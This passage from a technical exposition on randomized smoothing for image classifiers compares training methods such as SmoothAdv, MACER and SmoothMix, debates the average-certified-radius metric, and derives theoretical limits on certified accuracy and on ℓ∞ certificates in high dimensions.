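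Losing some labellings can also help, because it makes chance features of the training sample harder to fit. In the reported experiments, training accuracy came closer to test accuracy as the noise increased, though natural test accuracy and test accuracy under attack both eventually fell. The experiments used four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and noise training reportedly improved both the accuracy and the robustness of the smoothed classifier.

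### Should the training noise match the smoothing noise?

Cohen and colleagues argue for training with the same noise level that the vote uses. Suppose the aim is to maximise the sum, over training images, of the logarithm of the correct class's vote share. Each share is an average, over noise, of ones for correct answers and zeros for incorrect ones. A network can't be trained directly on these jumps between zero and one, so they replace each one or zero with the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is minus the usual log loss on noisy images. Minimising that loss therefore raises a lower bound on an approximation to the original sum, provided the training noise is the same as the noise in the vote.

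Another experiment in the same paper kept the smoothing noise at 0.50 and varied the noise used to train the base classifiers. Certified accuracy was lower when the two levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

This is compatible with Pal and Sulam's finding that the best α need not equal β, because one experiment measures clean risk and the other measures certified radius. Low clean risk requires only that the correct class win the vote, so a 51% share is as good as 99%, whereas a large certified radius requires a large share. The correct class's average share is the base classifier's noisy accuracy at level β, which is highest for the noisy Bayes classifier at that level. Matching α to β is therefore ideal for the average vote share, but not necessarily for the number of inputs on which the correct class wins.

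The earlier example, with two images 1 apart and the frog nine times as common as the toad, shows the difference. The smoothing noise is β = 0.5 throughout, and the base classifier is the noisy Bayes classifier for α. Its boundary is a plane, so smoothing doesn't move it, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

| Training noise α | Distance from frog to boundary | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.3 | Certified accuracy at radius 0.7 |
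|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 90% | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 2.70 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With α = 0.25, the boundary lies between the two images and the smoothed classifier labels both correctly. An engineer who looked only at clean risk would choose this level over the matched one. With α = 0.5, the boundary lies just beyond the toad, so the classifier mislabels the rare class but certifies the common one at a larger radius. The matched level necessarily has the highest noisy accuracy, but it has the best certified accuracy only at the larger of the two radii.

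In Cohen and colleagues' test, training with too little noise was worse than training with too much. The ideal classifiers do not explain this difference, but the way networks extrapolate may. The vote uses noise of 0.5, so a network trained at 0.25 has to classify images with twice as much noise as those it was trained on. If a network trained at 1.0 has learned to classify images with that much noise, it can probably also classify images with half as much.

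## Does the ideal classifier under noise give the highest certified accuracy?

No, at a fixed noise level, another base classifier can certify more inputs at a given radius than the ideal one, even with unlimited data and exact vote shares. The earlier example, in which the frog was nine times as common as the toad, showed this at radius 0.3. Unequal class sizes caused the difference there, but it can also arise when every input is equally common, because noisy accuracy and certified accuracy are calculated differently from the votes.

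### An average and a threshold

For an input x, let s(x) be the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly. Noisy accuracy is the average of s(x) over the data, and no classifier has a higher average than the noisy Bayes classifier. Certified accuracy at radius r is the fraction of inputs for which σΦ⁻¹(s(x)) is at least r, which is the same as

s(x) ≥ Φ(r/σ).

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, use the threshold in this form. (It comes from the short radius formula. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out, the full formula can certify some inputs whose top class has less than half of the votes.)

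Extra correct votes on an input don't raise certified accuracy if the input is already above the threshold or stays below it. Accuracy under noise therefore differs from certified accuracy in the way a party's share of the national vote differs from the number of seats it wins.

A high enough noisy accuracy guarantees some certified accuracy. If the noisy accuracy is a and the threshold is τ, certified accuracy is at least (a − τ)/(1 − τ), because the share of noisy copies classified correctly is at most 1 for inputs that reach the threshold and less than τ for the rest. At a radius of σ the threshold is 84%, so a noisy accuracy of 99% guarantees a certified accuracy of 94%, but 90% guarantees only 37%, and 84% guarantees none. The noisy Bayes classifier's certified accuracy is therefore close to the best possible when it makes few errors under noise, but may be far from it otherwise.

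### Three points on a line

Suppose three equally common inputs lie at −2, 0 and 2, with labels 1, 0 and 1, and σ = 1. A noisy input z is more likely to have come from the middle point than from either of the outer ones when

exp(2z − 2) + exp(−2z − 2) < 1,

which is true between −0.99 and 0.99. The noisy Bayes classifier answers 0 in that band and 1 outside it. The table compares it with a classifier that has a wider band and with one that always answers 1.

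| Base classifier | Correct-vote shares at −2, 0, 2 | Noisy accuracy | Certified at 0.4 | Certified at 0.7 | Certified at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Bayes (0 within ±0.99) | 0.845, 0.678, 0.845 | 78.9% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | none |
| 0 within ±1.23 | 0.780, 0.781, 0.780 | 78.0% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | none |
| Always 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 66.7% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

At radius 0.7, a point needs 75.8% of the votes to be certified. Under the noisy Bayes classifier, the outer points get more than this and the middle point gets less. Widening the band raises the middle point's share and lowers the outer points' shares. At radius 1.1 the threshold is 86.4%, slightly more than the outer points get. A classifier that doesn't try to certify the middle point can give both outer points enough votes to be certified. No classifier can certify more than two of the three points at that radius, because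 an attacker can move the middle point and an outer point to the same place.

Smoothing the noisy Bayes classifier gives boundaries at ±0.92, which are 0.92 from the middle point and 1.08 from the outer ones. An attack of size 1.1 therefore succeeds on all three points, so the certificate is not too conservative at that radius.

Choosing a different noise level for each radius would solve the problem on these data. At σ = 0.5 the noisy Bayes classifier certifies all three points at radius 0.7, and at σ = 1.5 it certifies both outer points at radius 1.1. But different parts of a data set may need different noise levels, even at the same radius. Suppose the data also include two inputs that are far from these three points and 2.4 apart, one nine times as common as the other. The noisy Bayes classifier can certify the rarer input at radius 1.1 only if σ is below 0.33, whereas the outer points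 of the original three need σ above about 1.23. No single noise level works for both groups, although a classifier that always predicted 1 near the original three points and put its boundary halfway between the two new inputs would protect as much of the data as possible at that radius.

### What the log loss leaves out

Cohen and colleagues' argument for noise training starts from the sum of the logarithms of the correct class's vote shares, which already differs from certified accuracy. The logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero, so a classifier with a high sum cannot have a share near zero on any input, whereas the highest certified accuracy at radius 1.1 requires leaving the middle point uncertified. On the three points, the sum is highest for a band of ±1.07, with shares of 0.71 in the middle and 0.83 outside. This band is wider than the noisy Bayes classifier's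 because an extra vote raises the logarithm more when the share is small.

Replacing the votes with the network's probabilities does not change the optimum, because a fully flexible network maximises the new sum by outputting only zeros and ones. The optimum changes in the last step, which uses Jensen's inequality to replace the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms. This gives the usual log loss, which puts the band back at ±0.99.

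The gap between the two averages can be large for networks that fall short of the ideal. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives "frog" a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy of a frog image. Its loss on this image is 0.51. A second network gives "frog" 0.999 on 90% of the copies and 0.1 on the rest, so its loss is 0.23. But the first network classifies every copy as a frog, so its certified radius is unlimited, while the second does so for 90% of the copies and has a radius of 1.28σ. For the first network, the log of the average equals the average of the logs, because its output never varies.

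Cohen and colleagues suspected that training for certified accuracy at a chosen radius would work better than noise training alone. A network can't be trained directly on a count of votes, so later methods replace the count with a smoother quantity.

### Training for the vote

SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, handles each training image as follows:

1. Draw between one and eight noise vectors.
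2. Alter the image, within a chosen distance, so as to lower the average probability that the network gives to the correct class over the noisy copies.
3. Add the same noise vectors to the altered image and train the network on the results with the original label.

The attack in step 2 works on the logarithm of the average, so it attacks the soft version of the vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average of the logarithms and found it ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, without noise in the attack, also gave noticeably worse certificates.

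On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 61% to 73% at radius 0.25, from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Salman and colleagues picked the best of several hundred trained networks at each radius, but with 10,000 test images this selection could explain only a small part of the gain. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images raised accuracy further at radii 0.25 and 0.5, to 81% and 63%. Allowing larger alterations to images during training raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones.

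The attacks are expensive. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, report 83 hours of training for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 hours for plain noise training. Their own method needs no attack because it puts the certified radius into the loss. Let p̂ be the average probability of the correct class over 16 noisy copies and q̂ that of its strongest rival. The loss for one image is

−log p̂ + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0), where ξ = Φ⁻¹(p̂) − Φ⁻¹(q̂).

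The certified radius of the soft vote is σξ/2, so the second term penalises small radii. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty, which applies only to images the soft vote classifies correctly. With γ = 8, the penalty stops at a radius of 4σ. Without such a limit, training would be unstable, because Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep as p̂ approaches 1. With one noisy copy and λ = 0, the method is plain noise training.

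At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, MACER raised certified accuracy from 41% to 53% at radius 0.5 and from 23% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, the corresponding gains were from 46% to 53% and from 37% to 43%. Training on CIFAR-10 took 62 hours at σ = 0.25, but a run with about a third as many passes through the data did nearly as well as SmoothAdv in a quarter of SmoothAdv's training time.

With λ = 4 and γ = 8, as Zhai and colleagues used at σ = 0.5, the total loss on the three points is about 39 for the noisy Bayes classifier's votes. It is only about 8 for a classifier that answers 1 everywhere except in a sliver around the middle point, because the loss includes a large penalty for a correct answer with a small radius but not for a wrong answer. The loss keeps falling as the band narrows from ±0.99 to that sliver, so training that started from the noisy Bayes classifier would end up misclassifying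 the middle point.

Jeong and Shin use neither an attack nor a formula for the radius. They observe that a network whose output is the same on every noisy copy of an image wins the vote unanimously, so they penalise variation. If F(x + ε) is the network's list of class probabilities on a noisy copy and F̄(x) is its average over copies, they add to the usual log loss λ times the average of

−Σ_k F̄_k(x) log F_k(x + ε).

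This term is small when the outputs agree with their average and that average is confident. It is 0.67 for the timid frog network and 0.78 for the confident one, so any λ above about 2.7 gives the timid network the lower total loss, which agrees with the result of the vote. The earlier penalty of Li and colleagues compared the outputs on noisy images with the output on the clean image, but the vote does not use the clean output.

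Two noisy copies per image are enough to compute the term. Jeong and Shin report a CIFAR-10 network that was more robust than those from the other methods they tested and also trained 2.7 times faster. Adding the term to SmoothAdv increased the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.785 to 0.799. But the term does not involve the correct label, so a classifier that confidently gives every input the same label satisfies it perfectly. Only the log loss prevents this.

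*SmoothMix* (2021) attributes small radii to overconfidence. If a training image is moved towards an adversarial example, with no limit on the distance, the smoothed classifier often becomes very confident of the wrong class. The method trains the network on blends of the original and adversarial images, with labels that shift from the correct class at the original to equal probabilities for all classes at the adversarial image, so that confidence falls gradually between them. The weight on this loss controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

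*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) uses the smoothed classifier's confidence on an image as an easily computed proxy for its robustness there. Training can then target more robustness on some images than on others, using separate losses for easy and hard images.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared all five methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and 100,000 noisy copies per test image. The table gives each method's certified accuracy in per cent at σ = 0.5.

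| Training method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0.684 |
| Consistency penalty | 64.1 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 0.738 |
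| Confidence-aware | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0.757 |

Compared with plain noise training, every newer method has lower accuracy on unattacked images and higher certified accuracy at large radii, with the crossover near radius 0.25. Some of the improvements in the original papers came from a weak baseline. Zhai and colleagues reported that at σ = 0.25, MACER classified 81% of unattacked images correctly and plain noise training 75%. When Sun and colleagues trained the baseline on four noisy copies of each image per step, MACER scored 79% and the baseline 81%.

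These networks are not ideal, so a method could improve on plain noise training either by coming closer to the noisy Bayes classifier or by moving away from it in a way that raises certified accuracy. The published figures suggest the second explanation, at least for SmoothMix. Noisy accuracy is the area under the curve that gives, for each p from 0 to 1, the fraction of inputs with a correct-vote share of at least p. The certified accuracies give the part of this curve above p = 0.5. A rough calculation from them puts SmoothMix ahead of plain noise training by about half a percentage point of noisy accuracy in that part. No figures are available below p = 0.5, but plain noise training is 8.1 points ahead at p = 0.5 itself, and an average lead of little more than 1 point below it would outweigh SmoothMix's gain. SmoothMix therefore probably has the lower noisy accuracy, even though its certified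 accuracy at radius 1.0 is 14 points higher.

### The dispute over average certified radius

The right-hand column of the table averages the certified radius over all test inputs, counting a misclassified input as zero. Zhai and colleagues adopted this average because two classifiers are hard to compare when each has the higher certified accuracy at some radii. Sun and colleagues later reviewed papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that tuned the base classifier and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on the average radius alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

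They object that the average radius depends mostly on easy inputs. The radius grows at a rate of 2.5σ per unit of vote share when the share is 0.5, about 38σ at 0.99, and about 300σ at 0.999. With 100,000 noisy copies, raising an input's share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising another input's share from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

Sun and colleagues prove that for any data set, a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average radius if the certification uses enough noisy copies. On two equally common classes, they compare such a classifier, which is wrong on half the inputs, with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every input and so classifies them all correctly. At σ = 1, the constant classifier has the higher average radius with 50 copies per input (0.565 against 0.544) and with 200 or more, but the lower one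 with 100.

On the three points, the average certified radius is 0.83 for the noisy Bayes classifier and 0.77 for the wider band. For the classifier that always answers 1, it is 2.54 with 100,000 copies, because the two outer points reach the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify. The classifier with the highest average is therefore the only one of the three that gets the middle point wrong. It is the right choice for someone who needs protection at radius 1.1, but the worst at 0.4.

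Mohapatra and colleagues observed that the average grows with σ only up to some level between 0.5 and 1.0, then falls because the decision regions shrink. In Sun and colleagues' results, plain noise training follows this pattern, with averages of 0.486, 0.562 and 0.534 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With confidence-aware training, the average keeps rising, to 0.815 at σ = 1.0, but clean accuracy at that level is 43%, compared with 51.5% for plain noise training.

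To test whether the newer methods neglect hard inputs, Sun and colleagues plotted the distribution of correct-vote shares across the test images. The newer methods produced more shares near one and more near zero than plain noise training did. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy and hard images influenced the network's weights at the end of training. The average influence of an easy image was 0.45 times that of a hard one under plain noise training, about equal under SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 times as strong under confidence-aware training. This ratio is only a rough guide to average radius, since the consistency penalty had a lower ratio (0.78) than SmoothAdv but a higher average radius.

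In their most telling experiment, they deliberately neglected hard images. They began with plain noise training, and after 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data they discarded every training image whose vote share was below about half. This removed 9% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at 0.5 and 42% at 1.0. They then sampled the remaining images more often if their radius was already large, and replaced random noise vectors with nearby ones of the same length that fooled the network. The networks had the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, and on ImageNet the method recovered between 85% and 97% of the best earlier gains.

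However, at moderate noise, the loss of clean accuracy seems to come from the deliberately chosen noise rather than from discarding hard images. The paper reports that at σ = 0.25, discarding alone left clean accuracy at 81% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 32% to 37%. At σ = 0.5, discarding and resampling together gave a clean accuracy of 68.5%, close to the 68.7% from plain noise training, and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 24% to 32%. Clean accuracy fell to 59% only when the deliberately chosen noise was added. The network was already getting the discarded images wrong, and dropping them seems to have freed votes for their neighbours, much as giving up the middle point did. At σ = 1.0, discarding alone did lower clean accuracy, from 51.5% to 46.8%.

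The same paper also contains a possible exception to the claim that every newer method sacrifices hard inputs. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, confidence-aware training matched plain noise training on clean images, at 43.6%, and had higher certified accuracy at every larger radius reported. At radius 2.0, it certified 26.8%, compared with 19.4% for plain noise training.

Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii, and they recommend new measures rather than discarding the methods. For a fixed certification routine, they suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. To compare classifiers under different numbers of noisy copies, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of vote shares. One classifier counts as better than another only if, for every vote share from one half upwards, it has at least as many inputs above that share.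 By that standard, none of the three classifiers on the line is better than another, and the choice depends on the radius the user needs.

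## What limits certified accuracy, whatever the base classifier?

The error rate of the noisy Bayes classifier limits how many inputs any base classifier can certify, although the noisy Bayes classifier does not always certify the most. The attack also limits certified accuracy, because two images with different labels cannot both be safe if an attacker can turn them into the same image. For attacks measured in norms such as ℓ∞, the limit also depends on the number of pixels.

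### A ceiling and a floor

By the short radius formula, an input needs a correct-vote share of at least t = Φ(r/σ) to count at radius r. If a fraction c of all inputs reach that share, they alone contribute at least ct to the base classifier's noisy accuracy. No classifier's noisy accuracy exceeds 1 − β_σ, so ct cannot exceed it either, which gives a ceiling:

certified accuracy at r ≤ (1 − β_σ) / Φ(r/σ).

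The same threshold t gave the earlier lower bound on certified accuracy, (A − t)/(1 − t), for a base classifier with noisy accuracy A. With A = 0.9 and r = σ/2, t is 69% and the bound is about 68%.

The table gives floors and ceilings on certified accuracy for two problems. The noisy Bayes classifier labels 90% of noisy inputs correctly in one problem and 70% in the other. The floors apply to that classifier, and the ceilings apply to every base classifier.

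| Radius | Threshold t | Floor and ceiling at 90% | Floor and ceiling at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% and 100% | 40% and 100% |
| 0.5σ | 69% | 68% and 100% | 3% and 100% |
| σ | 84% | 37% and 100% | 0% and 83% |
| 1.5σ | 93% | 0% and 96% | 0% and 75% |
| 2σ | 98% | 0% and 92% | 0% and 72% |

At radius 0 the formula gives 2(1 − β_σ). When β_σ is at most one half, this is at least 100%, so the noisy Bayes error does not limit the vote's accuracy on clean inputs. For the three points on a line, the noisy Bayes classifier was right on only 78.9% of noisy inputs, but its vote was right on all three points.

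The ceiling is often far above the certified accuracy any classifier can reach. For two equally common images a distance of 1 apart, with σ = 0.5, 1 − β_σ is 84%. The ceiling drops below 100% once r exceeds 0.5, which is also when an attacker can move both images to the same point. At r = 0.6, the ceiling is 95%, but the best possible certified accuracy is 50%. The ceiling never drops below 84%, however large r is.

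The denominator changes under the full radius formula, which also uses the runner-up's votes. With ten classes, a radius of σ can be certified when the correct class gets 61% of the votes instead of 84%, provided the other nine share the rest equally. The ceiling at that radius is then (1 − β_σ)/0.61, which rules out very little.

Nobody knows β_σ for photographs. A ceiling on accuracy requires proof that no classifier could exceed it. Testing a trained network on noisy images doesn't provide that proof, because the network's error rate may be well above β_σ.

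### Noise that stays within the attacker's reach

Zhang and Sun look for a limit on accuracy under attack, certified or not. The sound part of their argument uses noise that never moves an input farther than the attacker could. A classifier that labels an input correctly everywhere the attacker can move it also labels it correctly under this noise. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most accuracy under the noise, which is at most one minus the Bayes error under the noise.

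Gaussian noise at level σ moves an image much farther than the attacker can, so the argument does not carry over to it directly. That is why the ceiling for smoothing has Φ(r/σ) in the denominator.

Zhang and Sun also claim that optimising for robustness amounts to optimising for the noisy distribution. This doesn't follow, because accuracy under noise is an average over the region, while robustness requires a correct answer at every point in it. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where 90% of the inputs lay below 0.5, the best boundary under noise of up to ±0.1 was 0.58. Against attacks of size 0.1, that boundary has an error rate of 7.2%, compared with 4% for a boundary at 0.6. The sound version of the argument gives an upper limit of 98.2% on accuracy under attack, but the best achievable is 96%.

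With many pixels, the limit from evenly spread noise can be useless. Suppose two CIFAR-10-sized images from different classes are 1 apart and an attacker can move either by 0.6. No classifier can be robust on both. Noise spread evenly over a ball of radius 0.6 has a standard deviation of only 0.011 along the line between the images, so it practically never carries one image halfway to the other. The Bayes error is therefore almost zero, and the limit is almost 100%. Noise that always pushed each image towards the other would give the correct limit of 50%, but choosing such noise for real data requires knowing which directions lead towards images of another class.

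### The 67.49% estimate for CIFAR-10

Zhang and Sun use two definitions of robustness. Under the stricter one, a classifier fails at an input if any possible nearby input could have a label other than the one predicted. An image that people label "frog" 99% of the time and "toad" 1% of the time therefore always counts as a failure. Under the usual definition, "frog" would count as correct 99% of the time. On Moons, a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents, certified accuracy was 84.24% under the usual definition and less than 0.00001% under the strict one. Limits derived from the strict definition do not apply to published certified accuracies, which follow the usual one.

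For the usual definition, Zhang and Sun give a separate formula. They blur the data over the attack region, label each blurred input with the Bayes classifier for the blurred data, and blur those labels over the same region. An input counts as an error if the second blur mixes different labels there. Elsewhere, only the Bayes classifier's own errors count.

This formula does not always give a valid limit, because it counts the attack twice. For example, if all frogs are at 0 and all toads are at 1 on a line, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.4, a boundary at 0.5 classifies every attacked input correctly. The first blur spreads the frogs evenly from −0.4 to 0.4 and the toads from 0.6 to 1.4. The second spreads the "frog" labels up to 0.8 and the "toad" labels down to 0.2, so the labels overlap between 0.2 and 0.8. A quarter of the once-blurred inputs lie in this overlap, so the formula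 limits robust accuracy to 75% when 100% is possible.

The formula gave 67.49% for CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255, which can change every pixel value by up to two brightness steps. Zhang and Sun estimated the densities using kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each training image and adds up the bumps. Even 50,000 images are sparse in 3,072 dimensions, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

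They compare the estimate with certified accuracies that rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023 but stayed below it. This only weakly supports the estimate, because a limit can be wrong even if no existing classifier has exceeded it.

Smoothing provides a harder test of the 67.49% limit. A change of 2/255 on all 3,072 numbers has an ℓ2 norm of 0.435, so every certificate at that ℓ2 radius also covers this attack. Linear interpolation between the certified accuracies of Salman and colleagues' best networks at radii 0.25 and 0.5 gives about 68% at 0.435. Diffusion-based smoothing has since certified about 70% at around this radius. However, if such a figure comes from 500 test images, its margin of error is about ±4 percentage points, so it does not clearly refute the limit. The two-image example shows, without any such measurement, that the formula does not hold in general.

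### Allowing a small share of failures

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) applies the same approach to a weaker requirement. A prediction is probabilistically robust if it is correct and at most a fraction κ of the points in the surrounding region get a different answer. If Gaussian noise replaces the region, this requirement is almost the same as the threshold for certified accuracy, with 1 − κ instead of Φ(r/σ). A tolerance of κ = 0.1 would then correspond to a certified radius of 1.28σ for the smoothed classifier.

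With noise spread evenly over an ℓ∞ region of size ε, the same tolerance guarantees far less. The paper derives a region of size

ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/d))

within which the best classifier's answer cannot change. For κ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, that is about 0.05% of ε. Probabilistic robustness therefore costs little accuracy on images partly because it guarantees so little against an attacker. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255 and κ = 0.1, the best training method came within 0.2 percentage points of the estimated limit. The estimate inherits the problems of the earlier formula, since it applies that formula to the smaller region.

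Taking a vote within the region can reduce probabilistic robustness, although the paper states that it always improves it. In the experiments, voting did improve it, by between 0.1 and 5.3 points for three training methods on four data sets. But the proof relies on changing the classifier's answer at one point at a time, and a vote changes it everywhere at once. Suppose that in two dimensions the region is a disc of radius 1, and the classifier answers "frog" only within 0.949 of a frog image. Then it answers "frog" at 90% of the points in the region around that image, just enough for κ = 0.1. A vote shrinks the "frog" disc to a radius of about 0.74, and the share falls to 55%, so the prediction is no longer probabilistically robust.

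### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink as images grow

Because a shift of t in all d numbers has an ℓ2 norm of t√d, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. More generally, the ℓp norm adds up the p-th powers of the changes and takes the p-th root, and for p above 2 the guaranteed radius is

R / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 99% gives an ℓ∞ radius of 5.4 brightness steps on CIFAR-10. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, the same share gives 0.8 steps.

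Could a better kind of noise avoid this? Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that it cannot if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixel values, and runs as follows:

1. The noise adds a random amount to the sum, with a standard deviation of σ√d. Individual pixels' noise partly cancels, so this grows more slowly than d.
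2. An attacker who raises every pixel by t raises the sum by td, because these changes do not cancel.
3. The classifier answers "frog" when the sum is below some threshold, chosen to give the required vote share at the original image. The threshold is some multiple of σ√d above the original sum.
4. The attacker reaches the threshold when td equals that multiple of σ√d, so t needs to be only a multiple of σ/√d.

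Kumar and colleagues bound the multiple for every kind of noise using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. For two classes and a 99% vote, no such noise can guarantee an ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise guarantees 2.3σ/√d. If the shape of the noise stays fixed as d grows, the sum becomes approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the upper bound approaches the radius that Gaussian noise guarantees.

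Uniform noise over a cube gives much weaker ℓ∞ certificates, although it is the best choice for ℓ1. If the noise on each pixel is uniform between −b and b, shifting the cube by t in every coordinate leaves only a fraction (1 − t/2b)^d of it overlapping the original. Kumar and colleagues deduce that the ℓ∞ radius is always below 2b/d, even when the vote is unanimous. On CIFAR-10, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, this bound is about a seventh of one brightness step. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy, so changing the shape could not make up for a weaker certificate.

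Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. For a certificate to hold for every base classifier, noisy copies of the original and attacked images must be hard to tell apart. Otherwise, some base classifier could give them different labels. To make a shift in one direction hard to detect, the noise must be widely spread in that direction. In the ℓ∞ case, the attacker can make a change of length about ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise must be widely spread in all of them. Combining these spreads by Pythagoras' theorem shows that the average variance per pixel must grow in proportion to d. For a general p above 2, it must grow like d^(1 − 2/p).

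The theorem's lower bound on noise is far below what Gaussian noise needs. Suppose a certificate must cover changes of up to eight brightness steps in every pixel whenever the winning class leads by more than 50 percentage points. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the theorem requires an average noise level of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet, while Gaussian noise would need about 2.6 and 18. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out usable noise at CIFAR-10's size, although no one has found noise for this norm that comes close to the 0.09 bound.

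Other researchers reached similar limits using different methods. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, Hayes (2020) obtained a looser limit for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Laplace; Yang, Duan and colleagues generalised the result of Kumar and colleagues; and Wu and colleagues (2021) covered all noise that is the same in every direction.

### Does the number of pixels also limit ℓ2 certificates?

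Wu and colleagues show that the ℓ2 radius is at most 5/√d times a typical length of the noise, measured at a quantile that depends on the vote share. Gaussian noise at level σ has a length of about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ, whatever the number of pixels. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) takes this result to mean that the radius shrinks like 1/√d, but that follows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows, which means using less noise on each pixel.

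The ℓ∞ results also depend on what is held fixed. Suppose an engineer replaces each pixel in every image with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels. A base classifier can halve the noise by averaging each block, so it gets the same votes as before at twice the noise level. The ℓ2 radius doubles, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Blum and colleagues conclude that the required noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in an image, but this holds only if extra pixels do not make the image correspondingly easier to recognise under noise. In real high-resolution photographs, the extra pixels partly repeat their neighbours and partly add new information.

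*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) exploits this redundancy by smoothing in a lower-dimensional space. The projection discards features that vary little in the data, so an attacker can no longer use them. This can greatly enlarge the certified region in the discarded directions, but it does not help against changes that the projection keeps. For example, if the projection keeps overall brightness, the attack in the proof by Kumar and colleagues, which brightens every pixel equally, is as effective as before.

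### Learning more about the base classifier

All these limits on noise assume the worst base classifier consistent with the vote. An engineer who could rule out poor classifiers, such as one that labels photographs by the sum of their pixels, might certify a larger radius. The ceiling (1 − β_σ)/Φ(r/σ) would then no longer apply, because it assumes that the radius depends only on the vote. Certified accuracy would be limited only by the true robustness of the smoothed classifier, which cannot exceed that of the adversarial Bayes classifier.

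One way to do this is to certify with several kinds of noise, as Ettedgui and colleagues do. To show that such certificates can come arbitrarily close to the truth, they divide the input space into small cubes and query the base classifier with noise confined to one cube at a time. A cube counts as "frog" only if every answer in it is "frog". Together, the cubes that pass cover slightly less than the true "frog" region, and the gap shrinks as the cubes get smaller. Each cube needs its own queries, so the number of queries grows very rapidly with the dimension.

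Prior knowledge can drastically reduce the number of noises needed. If the engineer knows that the boundary is a cone with its tip at the input, two uniform noises of different widths are enough to determine the cone's angle and compute the perfect certificate. Nobody has this knowledge about a trained image classifier. Ettedgui and colleagues do not implement their certificates, and they describe the main remaining step, finding the worst classifier consistent with all the measurements, as a hard optimisation problem. They also describe earlier certificates that use both the value and the slope of the vote share. A flat boundary has the steepest possible slope for a given share, so a gentler slope rules out a flat boundary, but estimating even the first derivatives takes an enormous amount of computation.

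*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses a limit on the slope of the base classifier instead. Here the smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's probabilities, not its votes. In the usual worst case, the probability of "frog" jumps from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary. If it can change by at most L per unit of distance, it has to fall gradually over a distance of at least 1/L. Moving the image then changes the average more slowly. When the average is one half, the fastest possible change is

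L · (2Φ(1 / 2Lσ) − 1),

compared with 1/(σ√(2π)) for a sudden jump. The paper illustrates the gain with L = 4 and σ = 0.12. There the slope limit falls from 3.3 to 2.8, which makes small radii about 18% larger. With σ = 0.5 and the same L, the gain is only about 1%, because the noise already blurs the jump over a much wider distance than 1/L.

A network's true L is hard to find, so the table gives the paper's estimates and an upper bound found by multiplying the limits of the network's layers. The first network is an ordinary one with 110 layers, and the second, LiResNet, has layers designed to keep L small.

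| Training noise σ | Ordinary network: estimate | Ordinary network: upper bound | LiResNet: estimate | LiResNet: upper bound |
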